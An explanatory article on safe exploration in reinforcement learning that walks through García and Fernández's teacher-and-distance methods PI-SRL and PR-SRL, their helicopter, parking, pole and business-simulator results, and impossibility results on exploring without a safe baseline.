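# Safe exploration without a safe teacher or a distance between states

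## What is safe exploration, and what does it assume?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing serious harm along the way. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to score higher. The agent must try things it has not done before to improve, and some of these may wreck a robot, bankrupt a company or injure a bystander.

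Many of the methods that prevent this rely on two kinds of help. One is a teacher, a person or program that already behaves safely in the task and that the agent can copy or consult. The other is a distance between states, a number that measures how dissimilar two situations are. The agent uses this distance to decide whether its past experience applies to its current situation.

### A helicopter learning to hover

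Several early papers in the field used the same test, a simulated helicopter that must learn to hover in wind. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014; first released in 2012) took its version from a 2009 research competition. The *state* is the helicopter's situation at one moment, described by twelve numbers for its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. An *action* is what the agent does at that moment, here four numbers that set the controls. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and it lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes first. The helicopter counts as crashed if it drifts more than 20 metres from the target, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, tilts more than 30 degrees from the target orientation, or spins faster than two full turns per second.

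After every step the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) describes a reward for the hovering task that depends on the squared difference between the helicopter's state and the position it should hold, with a large added penalty for a crash. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Researchers compare policies by their expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

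Safe exploration is usually modeled as a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent knew the transition function, it could work out in advance which actions end in a crash. Most of the difficulty of safe exploration comes from the agent starting without that knowledge.

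### Why trial and error has to crash first

The simplest way to explore is at random. In a common scheme called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. With ε at 0.1, a full hover would contain about 600 random control inputs, and most helicopters would crash.

A smaller ε makes crashes rarer and learning slower, but an agent with no prior knowledge still has no reason to avoid a crash until it has crashed and received the penalty. A harsher penalty does not prevent the first crash either, because the agent learns of the penalty by incurring it. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that in a high-risk environment no agent can completely avoid bad outcomes without some external knowledge, meaning knowledge from outside its own interaction with the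 environment. An agent that generalises well might need only one crash to learn to avoid similar ones, but it would also need some way to tell which situations are similar.

Learning which states are risky can require many failures, as experiments with a method by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki show. Their agent learns to estimate how likely each state is to lead to failure, then favours actions with lower risk. When García and Fernández ran the method on the helicopter for 5,000 episodes, the agent took about 3,000 episodes to learn the estimate, and it learned from crashes. They also tried the method in a business simulator where failure meant bankruptcy, but the agent went bankrupt too rarely to learn the estimate.

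One could train the agent in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and then move the finished policy to the real machine. García and Fernández object that a simulator is not always available, and that behaviour that works in simulation often gets much worse in reality, so a policy that never crashed in the simulator may crash outside it. The agent then has to keep learning in the real environment, where crashes can do damage.

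### Error states and catastrophes

An *error state* is a state in which the episode ends with damage to the agent or to something else. Other episodes end harmlessly, for example when time runs out. The risk of a state under a policy is the probability that an agent that starts there and follows the policy will end in an error state. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state, and in every other state it depends on the policy.

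Some researchers have measured danger by how much the return varies from run to run. The García and Fernández survey reproduces a counterexample by Geibel and Wysotzki, a small grid with error squares and goal squares, where reaching a goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A policy that heads straight for the error squares fails reliably, so its return has no higher variance than that of a policy that heads straight for the goals.

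A *catastrophe* is an irreparable mistake, one that no later good behaviour can make up for (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*). Whether a helicopter crash is a catastrophe depends on the setting. In the simulator it is only an error state, because the program resets the helicopter and starts the next episode. After a real crash, as García and Fernández point out, there will probably be no helicopter left to learn with.

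Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes catastrophes by assuming *ergodicity*. This means that, given a suitable policy, the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that this assumption avoids the problem, and that an algorithm built for such a world may fail catastrophically in the real one. They deliberately leave open what it means for an agent to be "destroyed". It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards.

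### Three aims under one name

"Safe" can describe the learning process or the policy it produces, and papers do not always distinguish the two. The aim may be to cause no harm during learning, to limit harm during learning, or to end with a safe policy.

The strictest definition of safe exploration is no harm during learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formal version. Actions carry costs as well as rewards, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode stays within a threshold. A variant applies the threshold to single steps. With high probability, every policy that the paper's algorithms run while learning is safe in this sense, which the paper calls zero constraint violation. The algorithms need to start from a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the threshold by a margin.

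A guarantee of zero violation limits only the average cost over possible episodes, so a policy that counts as safe can still crash. Suppose a crash costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and the threshold is 0.01. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred then counts as safe. The designer can't set the threshold to zero, because costs are never negative and the starting policy's average cost has to be strictly below the threshold. Someone with only one real helicopter may want a stronger guarantee.

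A looser aim is to limit harm during learning: the agent may break the constraint, but its total violation stays under a bound. The bound may grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average violation per episode shrinks toward zero, or it may be a constant that holds however long learning lasts. Li and colleagues prove a constant bound for an agent that starts without a safe policy. Whether a bound on total violation is enough depends on the consequences of each violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with car collisions or voltage limits in a power grid. It accepts soft constraints in simulation or where the system can recover, as when a vehicle goes slightly too fast.

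If an engineer only needs the final policy to be safe, the agent can crash any number of times during learning, and the choice of exploration strategy matters little for safety. The 2009 helicopter competition scored entrants on their performance after the learning phase. When García and Fernández later ran the winning method against their own algorithm, PI-SRL, the winner earned slightly more total reward but crashed far more often, always early in learning. That result is a success by the competition's standard but would not be on a real machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise rules out a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly. From here on, safe exploration refers to the two aims that concern the learning itself.

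### The teacher

A teacher is any source of safe behaviour, such as a human pilot, a hand-written controller or an older program. Papers also call it a demonstrator, a mentor or a baseline policy. For self-driving cars, Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits.

Before learning starts, the teacher can give *demonstrations*, which are recorded runs of the task. The agent learns a first policy from these instead of having to discover one by accident. During learning, the agent can ask for *advice*, and the teacher answers with the action it would take in the agent's current state. Demonstrations alone are not enough, because an agent that tries to do better than its teacher will eventually reach a state that no demonstration covered, where it has to guess or ask.

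The teacher can be bad at the task. The controller that came with the competition software never crashed the helicopter, but it hovered badly, with an average total reward of about −78,000 per episode, where a near-optimal policy gets about −14,000. The agent can close that gap by exploring. The safety requirement is stricter, but still modest. García and Fernández expect the demonstrations to be safe, but they ask only that advice in unfamiliar states lower the chance of an error, or at least be safer than random exploration. The teacher's advice can make a method only as safe as the teacher is in the states where the agent asks for help.

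### Distance and smoothness

When should the agent ask? In a space of twelve continuous numbers it will almost never see exactly the same state twice, so it needs a rule for when a new state is close enough to an old one. In mathematics a distance *d* assigns a number, zero or greater, to every pair of states and obeys three axioms:

1. The distance is zero only for identical states: *d*(*s*, *s*′) = 0 exactly when *s* = *s*′.
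2. It is symmetric: *d*(*s*, *s*′) = *d*(*s*′, *s*).
3. It obeys the triangle inequality: *d*(*s*, *s*″) ≤ *d*(*s*, *s*′) + *d*(*s*′, *s*″), so a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct way.

The most familiar example is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the numbers that describe two states. Two helicopter states that differ only by 3 metres in one horizontal direction and 4 metres in the other are 5 apart. Two states that differ only by 5 metres per second of forward speed are also 5 apart, whether or not the two differences are equally dangerous.

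The axioms are easy to satisfy. A rule that gives 0 for identical states and 1 for every other pair meets all three, but it is useless for learning because it makes every new state equally unfamiliar. A useful distance also needs *smoothness*, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. If the helicopter leans slightly more than it did a moment ago, nearly the same correction should have nearly the same effect. García and Fernández also assume that nearby states have similar best actions. Under both assumptions, an action that was safe in a stored state is probably safe a short distance away. Later theory formalizes this as local generalization, with a loss of safety proportional to the distance. Smoothness can fail at an edge such as a cliff, where the positions one step before and one step past it are close by any ordinary measure but only the first is safe.

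### Regret, with and without recovery

Theorists judge how well an agent learns by its *regret*, the total amount by which it does worse than a reference policy, such as the teacher's, over the whole of learning. If an agent earns one point less than its teacher on 100 out of 10,000 steps and matches it on the rest, its regret is 100, or 0.01 points per step. The standard goal is for this average to approach zero as learning goes on, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they keep getting rarer.

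That goal makes sense only if the agent survives its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume it will, and in effect try every possible behaviour. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each step. A helicopter with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each step has about a quarter of one per cent chance of surviving 6,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter goal, in which the total shortfall against the mentor, not just the average, approaches zero as the planned length of the run grows. The agent acts for itself when the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor, so it needs both a teacher and a distance between states.

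### Other kinds of prior knowledge

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández divide safe learning methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. The first group may maximise the worst possible return, subtract a measure of risk from the return, or impose constraints, and most of these methods aim at a safe final policy. The second group either guides exploration with a risk measure, which gives no protection until the agent has learned the measure, or uses external knowledge: a good starting point for learning, a policy derived from demonstrations, or a teacher's advice. A teacher can provide all three kinds of external knowledge. Distance is one of several signals the agent can use to decide when to ask the teacher for advice. In other methods, the agent asks when it rates all its actions about equally or enters a state that somebody has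 labelled unsafe in advance, and in some the teacher watches and decides when to step in. Distance has the advantage of working from the first step without a list of dangers or a constant observer.

García and Fernández list both assumptions among the limits of their method. Not every domain has a teacher that can demonstrate the task safely, and the method applies only where somebody can define a distance between states and the dynamics are reasonably smooth. Many tasks may fall outside those limits, and they are not obviously less dangerous than the rest. What can an agent still learn safely when nobody can demonstrate the task, or when nobody can say which states are alike?

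## How do a teacher and a distance make exploration safe?

An agent that has both a teacher and a distance can use the distance to tell when a state is far from those it has experienced, and then hand control to the teacher. García and Fernández describe a simple method of this kind, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning).

### A memory of cases

PI-SRL stores the agent's policy as a list of cases. Each case contains a state *s*, the action *a* to take there, and an estimate *V*(*s*) of the return the agent can expect from that state onward. In a new state, the agent finds the nearest stored state by Euclidean distance. If that state is near enough, the agent takes the action stored with it.

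"Near enough" means within a threshold θ. A state is *known* if the nearest stored state is at most θ away, and *unknown* otherwise. The *case-based risk function* is 0 for a known state and 1 for an unknown one. This is not the risk defined earlier, which was the probability of ending in an error state. A case-based risk of 1 means only that the agent has no case for the state, which may be harmless. Treating a value of 0 as safe relies on the assumption that no error state lies within θ of a stored one.

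To set θ, the user lets the teacher perform the task and averages the distance between successive states *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ of the run:

θ = [*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) + *d*(*s*₂, *s*₃) + … + *d*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ)] / (*n* − 1)

A state then counts as known if it lies within one average step of a state in memory. If the threshold θ is too large, the agent treats unknown states as known and may do damage there.

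In an invented example, a helicopter moves only up and down. Its state consists of its height above the target in metres and its vertical speed in metres per second. The teacher's run passes through three states, and the agent stores each one with the change the teacher made to the throttle there.

| Case | Height | Speed | Throttle change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
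| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Cases 1 and 2 are 0.3 apart. Cases 2 and 3 are √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 apart. θ is the average of these two distances, 0.4.

Suppose the agent is 0.9 metres above the target and sinking at 0.2 metres per second. Its distances to the three cases are 0.22, 0.14 and 0.50. Case 2 is nearest and well inside the threshold, so the state is known and the agent changes the throttle by −0.1. Then a gust leaves it at 0.6 metres, sinking at 1.2 metres per second. The distances are now 1.26, 0.98 and 0.60. Even the nearest, case 3, is outside the threshold, so the state is unknown and the teacher acts. Case 3's action worked for a descent half as fast, but the agent has no evidence that it would be enough here.

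### Cloning the teacher

The first stage of PI-SRL builds a set of cases that behaves like the teacher. In the hovering task, García and Fernández recorded the teacher for 100 episodes of 6,000 steps and stored all 600,000 steps as cases. An agent that always copied the nearest case crashed the helicopter continually.

They attribute this to errors that build up. The stored action is never exactly right for a new state, so the helicopter drifts a little off the teacher's path. There the nearest stored case is farther away and its action fits less well, which causes more drift. Recording the teacher for longer helps only slowly, because the teacher rarely visits the states that the agent's errors lead to.

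PI-SRL therefore puts the agent in control from the start, with an empty memory. In a known state, the agent uses its stored action. In an unknown state, the teacher acts, and the agent stores the state with the teacher's action. At first the teacher does all the flying, but the agent takes over as its memory fills with cases from the unknown states it actually reaches. The helicopter clone built this way did not crash. Its memory held at most 49,735 cases, about a twelfth as many as in the earlier attempt that failed. It hovered slightly worse than the teacher, with an average total reward of about −85,000 per episode, compared with the teacher's −78,000.

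The limit on memory comes from the teacher's runs too. If every run follows the same path, the *n* states of a single run are enough. Where the runs spread out, the user adds roughly one case for every θ of spread:

maximum number of cases = *n* + Σᵢ ⌊(largest distance between the *i*-th state of the first run and the *i*-th state of any other run) / θ⌋

The brackets mean "round down". When the memory exceeds this limit, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

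Storing everything worked in two of García and Fernández's other tasks, parking a car and running a simulated company, but it usually failed at balancing a pole. The episode lengths fit their explanation. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps in pole balancing and 6,000 in hovering, but only 52 in the company simulator, so errors have little time to build up there.

### Exploring around the stored actions

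A clone does no better than its teacher, so in the second stage the agent looks for improvements. It first estimates each case's value by running the clone repeatedly and averaging the returns that follow the case's first use in an episode. Then it starts to vary its actions.

In a known state, the agent draws its action from a bell curve centred on the stored action, with standard deviation σ. In the small example, if σ is 0.01, the agent in the first new state changes the throttle by between −0.12 and −0.08 about 95 per cent of the time. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known state. The agent therefore experiments only close to stored cases, and σ, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter, controls how far its actions vary from the stored ones.

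After each episode the agent decides what to keep. It learns only from episodes whose total reward comes within 5 per cent of the best so far, which normally excludes any that ended in a crash. In a good enough episode it checks every action it varied by computing

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward for the action and *s*′ is the state that followed. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the agent expected from that state, so the varied action replaces the stored one. The states where the teacher stepped in become new cases. The known region grows at its edges in this way, and it shrinks elsewhere as the agent deletes cases it no longer uses.

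The user finds σ by trial, starting at 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great. This is awkward on a real machine, because the user learns that σ is too large when something breaks.

### Four simulated tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four tasks, each with a hand-written controller as teacher.

In the parking task, a car moves at a constant speed and the agent only steers. An obstacle stands between the car and the garage, and the teacher takes the longer route around it. In pole balancing, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright on it. The helicopter task is the hovering problem described earlier. In SIMBA, a business simulator built for teaching, the agent runs a company against five programmed competitors and sets ten quantities each round, such as the selling price and the advertising budget.

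| Task | Numbers per state / action | What counts as failure | θ | Maximum cases | Teacher's average result per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 / 1 | Hitting the wall or the obstacle | 0.01 | 207 | 4.75 |
| Pole balancing | 4 / 1 | Pole tilts over 12 degrees, or cart leaves the track | 0.02 | 12,572 | 9,292 |
| Helicopter | 12 / 4 | Crash | 0.3 | 49,735 | −78,036 |
| SIMBA | 12 / 10 | Losses above 10 per cent of net assets | 100 | 513 | €5.24 million |

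The thresholds range from 0.01 for parking to 100 for SIMBA, but they can't be compared directly because a distance depends on the units of its variables, and SIMBA's state includes material costs and financial expenses. In the parking task, the car moves half a metre per step, so the formula would give a θ of at least 0.5 if the coordinates were in metres. García and Fernández presumably rescaled them first. The formula adjusts θ to the overall scale of the variables, but it doesn't correct for differences in scale between them, so a variable with much larger values than the rest dominates the distance.

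The results below are averages over ten runs of each task.

| Task | Less noise | Setting with the highest reward | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking, 500 attempts | σ = 0.0009: no collisions, reward close to the teacher's | σ = 0.09: 78.8 collisions, total reward 3,053 | σ = 0.9: many more collisions, lower reward |
| Pole balancing, 12,000 episodes | σ = 0.0000009: fewer failures, lower reward | σ = 0.00009 | σ = 0.0009: more failures, lower reward |
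| Helicopter, 5,000 episodes | σ = 0.0009: no crashes, total reward −180.1 million | σ = 0.009: few crashes, total reward −75.7 million | σ = 0.09: more crashes, no gain in reward |
| SIMBA, 100 episodes | σ = 0.9 and σ = 9: no bankruptcies, lower reward | σ = 90: few bankruptcies, total reward 6,694 | σ = 900: more bankruptcies, lower reward |

In every task, more noise increases the reward up to a point, and after that it only causes more failures. The setting with the highest reward is not always one that most people would call safe. In the parking task, the agent averaged a reward of 6.1 per attempt, compared with the teacher's 4.75, but it hit something in almost one attempt out of six.

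The helicopter results are better than García and Fernández suggest when they call performance at the lower noise levels quite weak. At σ = 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 per episode, cutting the teacher's loss by more than half, and didn't crash in any of the ten runs. Raising σ to 0.009 improved the average to about −15,000, close to the best known policies, but also led to the first crashes. Someone who can't replace a crashed helicopter might well choose the lower setting.

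### How PI-SRL compares with its rivals

García and Fernández ran two other methods on the same tasks, both with help from the teacher. The first, which won the 2009 helicopter competition, evolves a population of neural networks. Its starting population included a network that copied the same teacher. The second, by Geibel and Wysotzki, started from the finished clone. It ranks states by ξ*V*(*s*) − ρ(*s*), where ρ is the learned probability of ending in an error state and ξ sets the weight of reward relative to risk.

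At least one setting of PI-SRL beat Geibel and Wysotzki's method on both reward and failures in every task. In pole balancing, with ξ set to 0 so that only risk mattered, Geibel and Wysotzki's agent took about 6,000 episodes to learn ρ, twice as many as in the helicopter task. After that it failed less often, but it balanced the pole badly. PI-SRL also beat the evolutionary method on both measures in every task except the helicopter, where PI-SRL crashed less often but got slightly less reward.

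PI-SRL's helicopter crashes came later in learning, once exploration had changed the policy, while the competing method's came early. A start without crashes is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a PI-SRL run will be free of them.

### Where the failures come from

PI-SRL has no information about where the error states are. It keeps the agent near familiar states, which protects the agent only if those states are far from dangerous ones.

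The helicopter's known region was well inside the crash limits from the beginning, and crashes were rare. In pole balancing, parts of the region the agent learned from the teacher were close to the point where the pole falls, and small changes of action could cross it. The reward is higher when the pole is upright, so the agent moved away from this edge as it learned. García and Fernández counted 126 failures in the first 4,000 episodes of their high-noise runs and 117 in the remaining 8,000.

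In the parking task, the agent moved towards danger as it learned. It first shortened the teacher's route by passing closer to the obstacle. Later it found a shorter way round the other side, and by the 200th attempt it had deleted the cases for the old route. García and Fernández accept that where the known region borders the error states, the agent will often explore into an error.

Another parking experiment bears on García and Fernández's claim that PI-SRL is completely safe if the user stops after cloning. After building the clone, they tripled the random noise in the steering, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3, and set σ to zero so that the agent added no variation of its own. The agent still had the teacher to fall back on, yet it repeatedly collided with the wall. The clone had been safe at the noise level at which it learned. A machine whose steering wears out, or a helicopter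 that meets stronger wind than before, could lose that safety without any exploration.

### Calling the teacher before the edge

In PI-SRL, the teacher takes over only after the agent has left the known region, which may be too late. The agent is still experimenting at a distance of 0.99θ, and the teacher steps in at 1.01θ, when the helicopter may already be falling too fast for any action to save it. In 2019 García and Fernández presented a successor, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), in which the teacher steps in more often as the agent nears the edge of the known region.

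PR-SRL replaces the yes-or-no rule with a probability *p* that the teacher acts on this step. If *d* is the distance to the nearest stored state, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*k*/θ)(*d* − θ + θ/*k*)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1. The user chooses *k*, which sets how steeply the curve rises. When *k* is very large, the curve is almost the same as the old step.

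The term θ/*k* shifts the curve to the left. Without it, *p* would be one half exactly at the threshold, and an agent just outside the known region would keep experimenting about half the time. With it, *p* at the threshold is 0.73 for every *k*. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would shift the curve to the right. The paper's explanation and its results both fit a shift to the left, so the formula here uses that.)

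A small *k* makes the agent very cautious. At *k* = 1, the teacher acts half the time even in a state that exactly matches a stored one, compared with less than 1 per cent of the time at *k* = 6, so the agent has much less opportunity to find anything better. In the small example, with *k* = 6, the teacher would act with a probability of about 5 per cent in the first new state and 98 per cent in the second.

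PR-SRL also drops the cloning stage and begins with an empty memory, so the teacher takes nearly every action at first. García and Fernández suggest this makes the early episodes safer. But when they ran the old PI-SRL with an empty memory, it had about as many failures as with a clone, so the results that follow are probably due mostly to the new curve.

### Fewer crashes from more mistakes

With a smooth curve, the agent sometimes calls the teacher in a known state, which is merely overcautious, or experiments in an unknown one, which is dangerous. García and Fernández counted both kinds of mistake per helicopter episode of 6,000 steps, here for *k* = 12.

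| Rule for calling the teacher | Known states treated as unknown | Unknown states treated as known |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL's yes-or-no rule | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid without the shift | 483 | 122 |
| Sigmoid with the shift | 739 | 47 |

The shift removed more than 60 per cent of the dangerous mistakes at the cost of about 250 extra calls to the teacher.

By this measure, the yes-or-no rule never misjudges a state, yet the helicopter crashes more often under it than under the shifted sigmoid at lower values of *k*. The measure relies on θ to determine which states the agent can handle, but θ is only the average length of a step in one run of the teacher. The supposedly needless advice seems to help because some of it arrives while the helicopter can still recover.

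In ten runs of 5,000 helicopter episodes each, PR-SRL with the shifted curve had no crashes when *k* was 1, 3 or 6, but it did crash at *k* = 12. Lower values of *k* reduced reward, though at *k* = 6 the agent did about as well as PI-SRL. The pattern was the same in SIMBA over 100 episodes per run, with no bankruptcies up to *k* = 6 and some at *k* = 12. Without the shift, PR-SRL did fail, although at *k* = 6 it crashed the helicopter less often than PI-SRL. These results depend on a teacher that never fails, and failures returned when García and Fernández used one that sometimes crashed.

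This is an empirical result in two simulators. García and Fernández prove no bound on the probability of a crash, and they say that their guidelines for choosing the settings cannot guarantee exploration without failures. Ten runs of 5,000 episodes without a crash are good evidence that crashes are rare. But if each episode independently had a 1 in 17,000 chance of a crash, all 50,000 would still pass without one about one time in twenty. For SIMBA, with only 1,000 episodes in all, the corresponding chance per episode is about 1 in 330.

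The clean record also leaves out crashes in the earlier runs used to choose σ. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny σ and a small *k* and raising them gradually, so that the user can stop before anything breaks. In these experiments they instead fixed σ at the value that had earned PI-SRL its highest reward in those earlier runs. An engineer with a new machine would have no such runs, and would have to raise σ and *k* gradually or accept some damage.

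*Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Shafie, 2020) later moved PR-SRL from simulation to a real NAO, a small humanoid robot. Learning started from a preset walk that kept the robot upright. The robot learned to walk faster, and it fell less often during learning than with competing algorithms. This result is weaker than the clean record in simulation, but more useful for work with real robots.

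PI-SRL and PR-SRL measure how far the agent is from states it can handle. *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) describes an algorithm for tasks with discrete states that instead estimates the risk of a new state by how similar it is to known risky states.

### Where the method applies

The first condition García and Fernández give for their approach is a safe teacher. In practice, the teacher has to be a program because it must give advice so often. In the helicopter task, PI-SRL spent about 667 steps per episode in unknown states, which comes to more than three million requests for advice over 5,000 episodes.

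The second condition is smoothness and the assumption that nearby states have similar best actions. The paper calls both mandatory. If either fails, a stored action may be wrong even a short distance from the state where the agent learned it, and the agent will take it without asking the teacher because the new state counts as known.

The third, which García and Fernández state outright in the 2019 paper, is that somebody can define a distance between states. They used Euclidean distance throughout and picked tasks where earlier researchers had used it successfully. The experiments therefore show what the method can do with a suitable distance, but give little evidence of how often a new task will have one.

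Finally, the agent must be able to store its cases and search them in time, and imitating a complicated teacher in an unpredictable environment may take too many. García and Fernández suggest raising θ so that each case covers more states, but warn that the final policy may perform worse. Exploration may also become less safe, because a larger θ lets the agent experiment farther from anything the teacher has shown it.

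## Can an agent explore safely with no safe behaviour to start from?

PI-SRL and PR-SRL hand control to a teacher whenever the agent is in an unfamiliar state, and at the start every state is unfamiliar. An agent without a teacher has to choose its first action with no evidence about what any action does. Several proofs show that such an agent can guarantee little, but each depends on assumptions that a designer may be able to change.

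### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot choose again. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

No algorithm can guarantee a good result here. Suppose two worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. Before its first choice the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it picks a given action with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore reaches Heaven with probability *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other, and the smaller of these is at most one half. If the agent earns 1 point per step in Heaven and none in Hell, then in at least one of the worlds its expected regret against the best policy is at least *T*/2 over *T* steps.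 This is an average of at least 1/2 per step, however large *T* is.

The agent could avoid Hell if it had a third action that kept it where it is and earned half a point per step. But if one of the untried actions leads to Heaven, an agent that always stays put will forever earn half a point per step less than it could. A known safe action therefore lets the agent guarantee safety, but not near-optimal reward.

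Some theorists avoid the problem by judging the agent only on how well it acts from its current state onward. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, since nothing it could do there would earn more. This standard is dangerous, even though it looks very easy to meet.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues study this standard, which theorists call *asymptotic optimality*. Let *V* be the discounted reward the agent can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *V*\* be the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from the same point, discounted and scaled in the same way. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap *V*\* − *V* shrinks to zero with probability 1, and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time does. The environment never resets, and both definitions require this result in every computable environment,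 meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any precision.

The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's actual environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action there leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually lose any recurring chance to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

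The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some manoeuvre 1,000 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which attempt 1,001 brings maximal reward forever. The agent never collects that reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent can't stop after 1,000 attempts, or after any other number.

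If one of those manoeuvres has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000, and it will make infinitely many. A slightly weaker conclusion holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the agent is destroyed, or the opportunities for its destruction become so rare that their share of its time does not stay above zero.

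"Incapacitated" is an interpretation, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself, much as a psychiatric hospital takes away a patient's pens. They accept that a chess program can't destroy itself either, and that this is no handicap. An agent could also satisfy the theorem without coming to harm if its owners had removed every serious hazard from its surroundings.

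The theorem gives no timescale, so an agent might run for centuries before it comes to harm. More importantly, the theorem covers only asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible in every computable environment. An agent can have a less demanding goal. Cohen and colleagues point to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment a starting probability and then maximises expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

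They illustrate this with a simplified agent of the same kind. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts out thinking there is an even chance that this step never comes. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the reward will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops trying. If the reward would have begun at step 200, the agent never finds out. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question.

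The theorem shows that one particular goal is incompatible with surviving in a dangerous world, not that safe exploration is impossible. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the field needs a different goal, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### A limit on expected cost

Research on *constrained Markov decision processes*, the setting described earlier, keeps the goal of near-optimal reward but assumes that the effects of a mistake don't carry over from one episode to the next, because the agent starts each episode from the beginning. The expected total cost of an episode has a fixed limit, and the agent doesn't know the transition function, the rewards or the costs.

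Regret is measured against the best safe policy. The strictest goal is again zero violation from the first episode on. An agent that knows nothing can't achieve this, for much the same reason as in Heaven or Hell. Suppose the limit is 8 and there are two policies, with expected costs of 0 and 20, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it chooses between them at random, its expected cost is at least 10 in one of the two possible worlds, whatever odds it uses, so it may break the limit in the first episode.

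Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee both safety and an average regret that shrinks to zero. This is true even in a *bandit* problem, where there is only one state and the agent picks an action each round. The usual source for the general result is *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022).

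The usual further assumption is a safe baseline, meaning that the agent knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption for its algorithm OptPess-LP, and *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) makes it for the algorithm of the same name. Both also assume that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost, although Liu and colleagues show that it does not need to. The baseline can earn very little reward, since only its *safety slack* matters, which is the distance between its expected cost and the limit.

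### Why slack matters

Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs 6, and an untested policy might cost as much as 20. The agent can run the untested policy in some episodes and the baseline in the rest, choosing at random before each episode. If it picks the untested policy with probability *q*, its expected cost is at most

20*q* + 6(1 − *q*)

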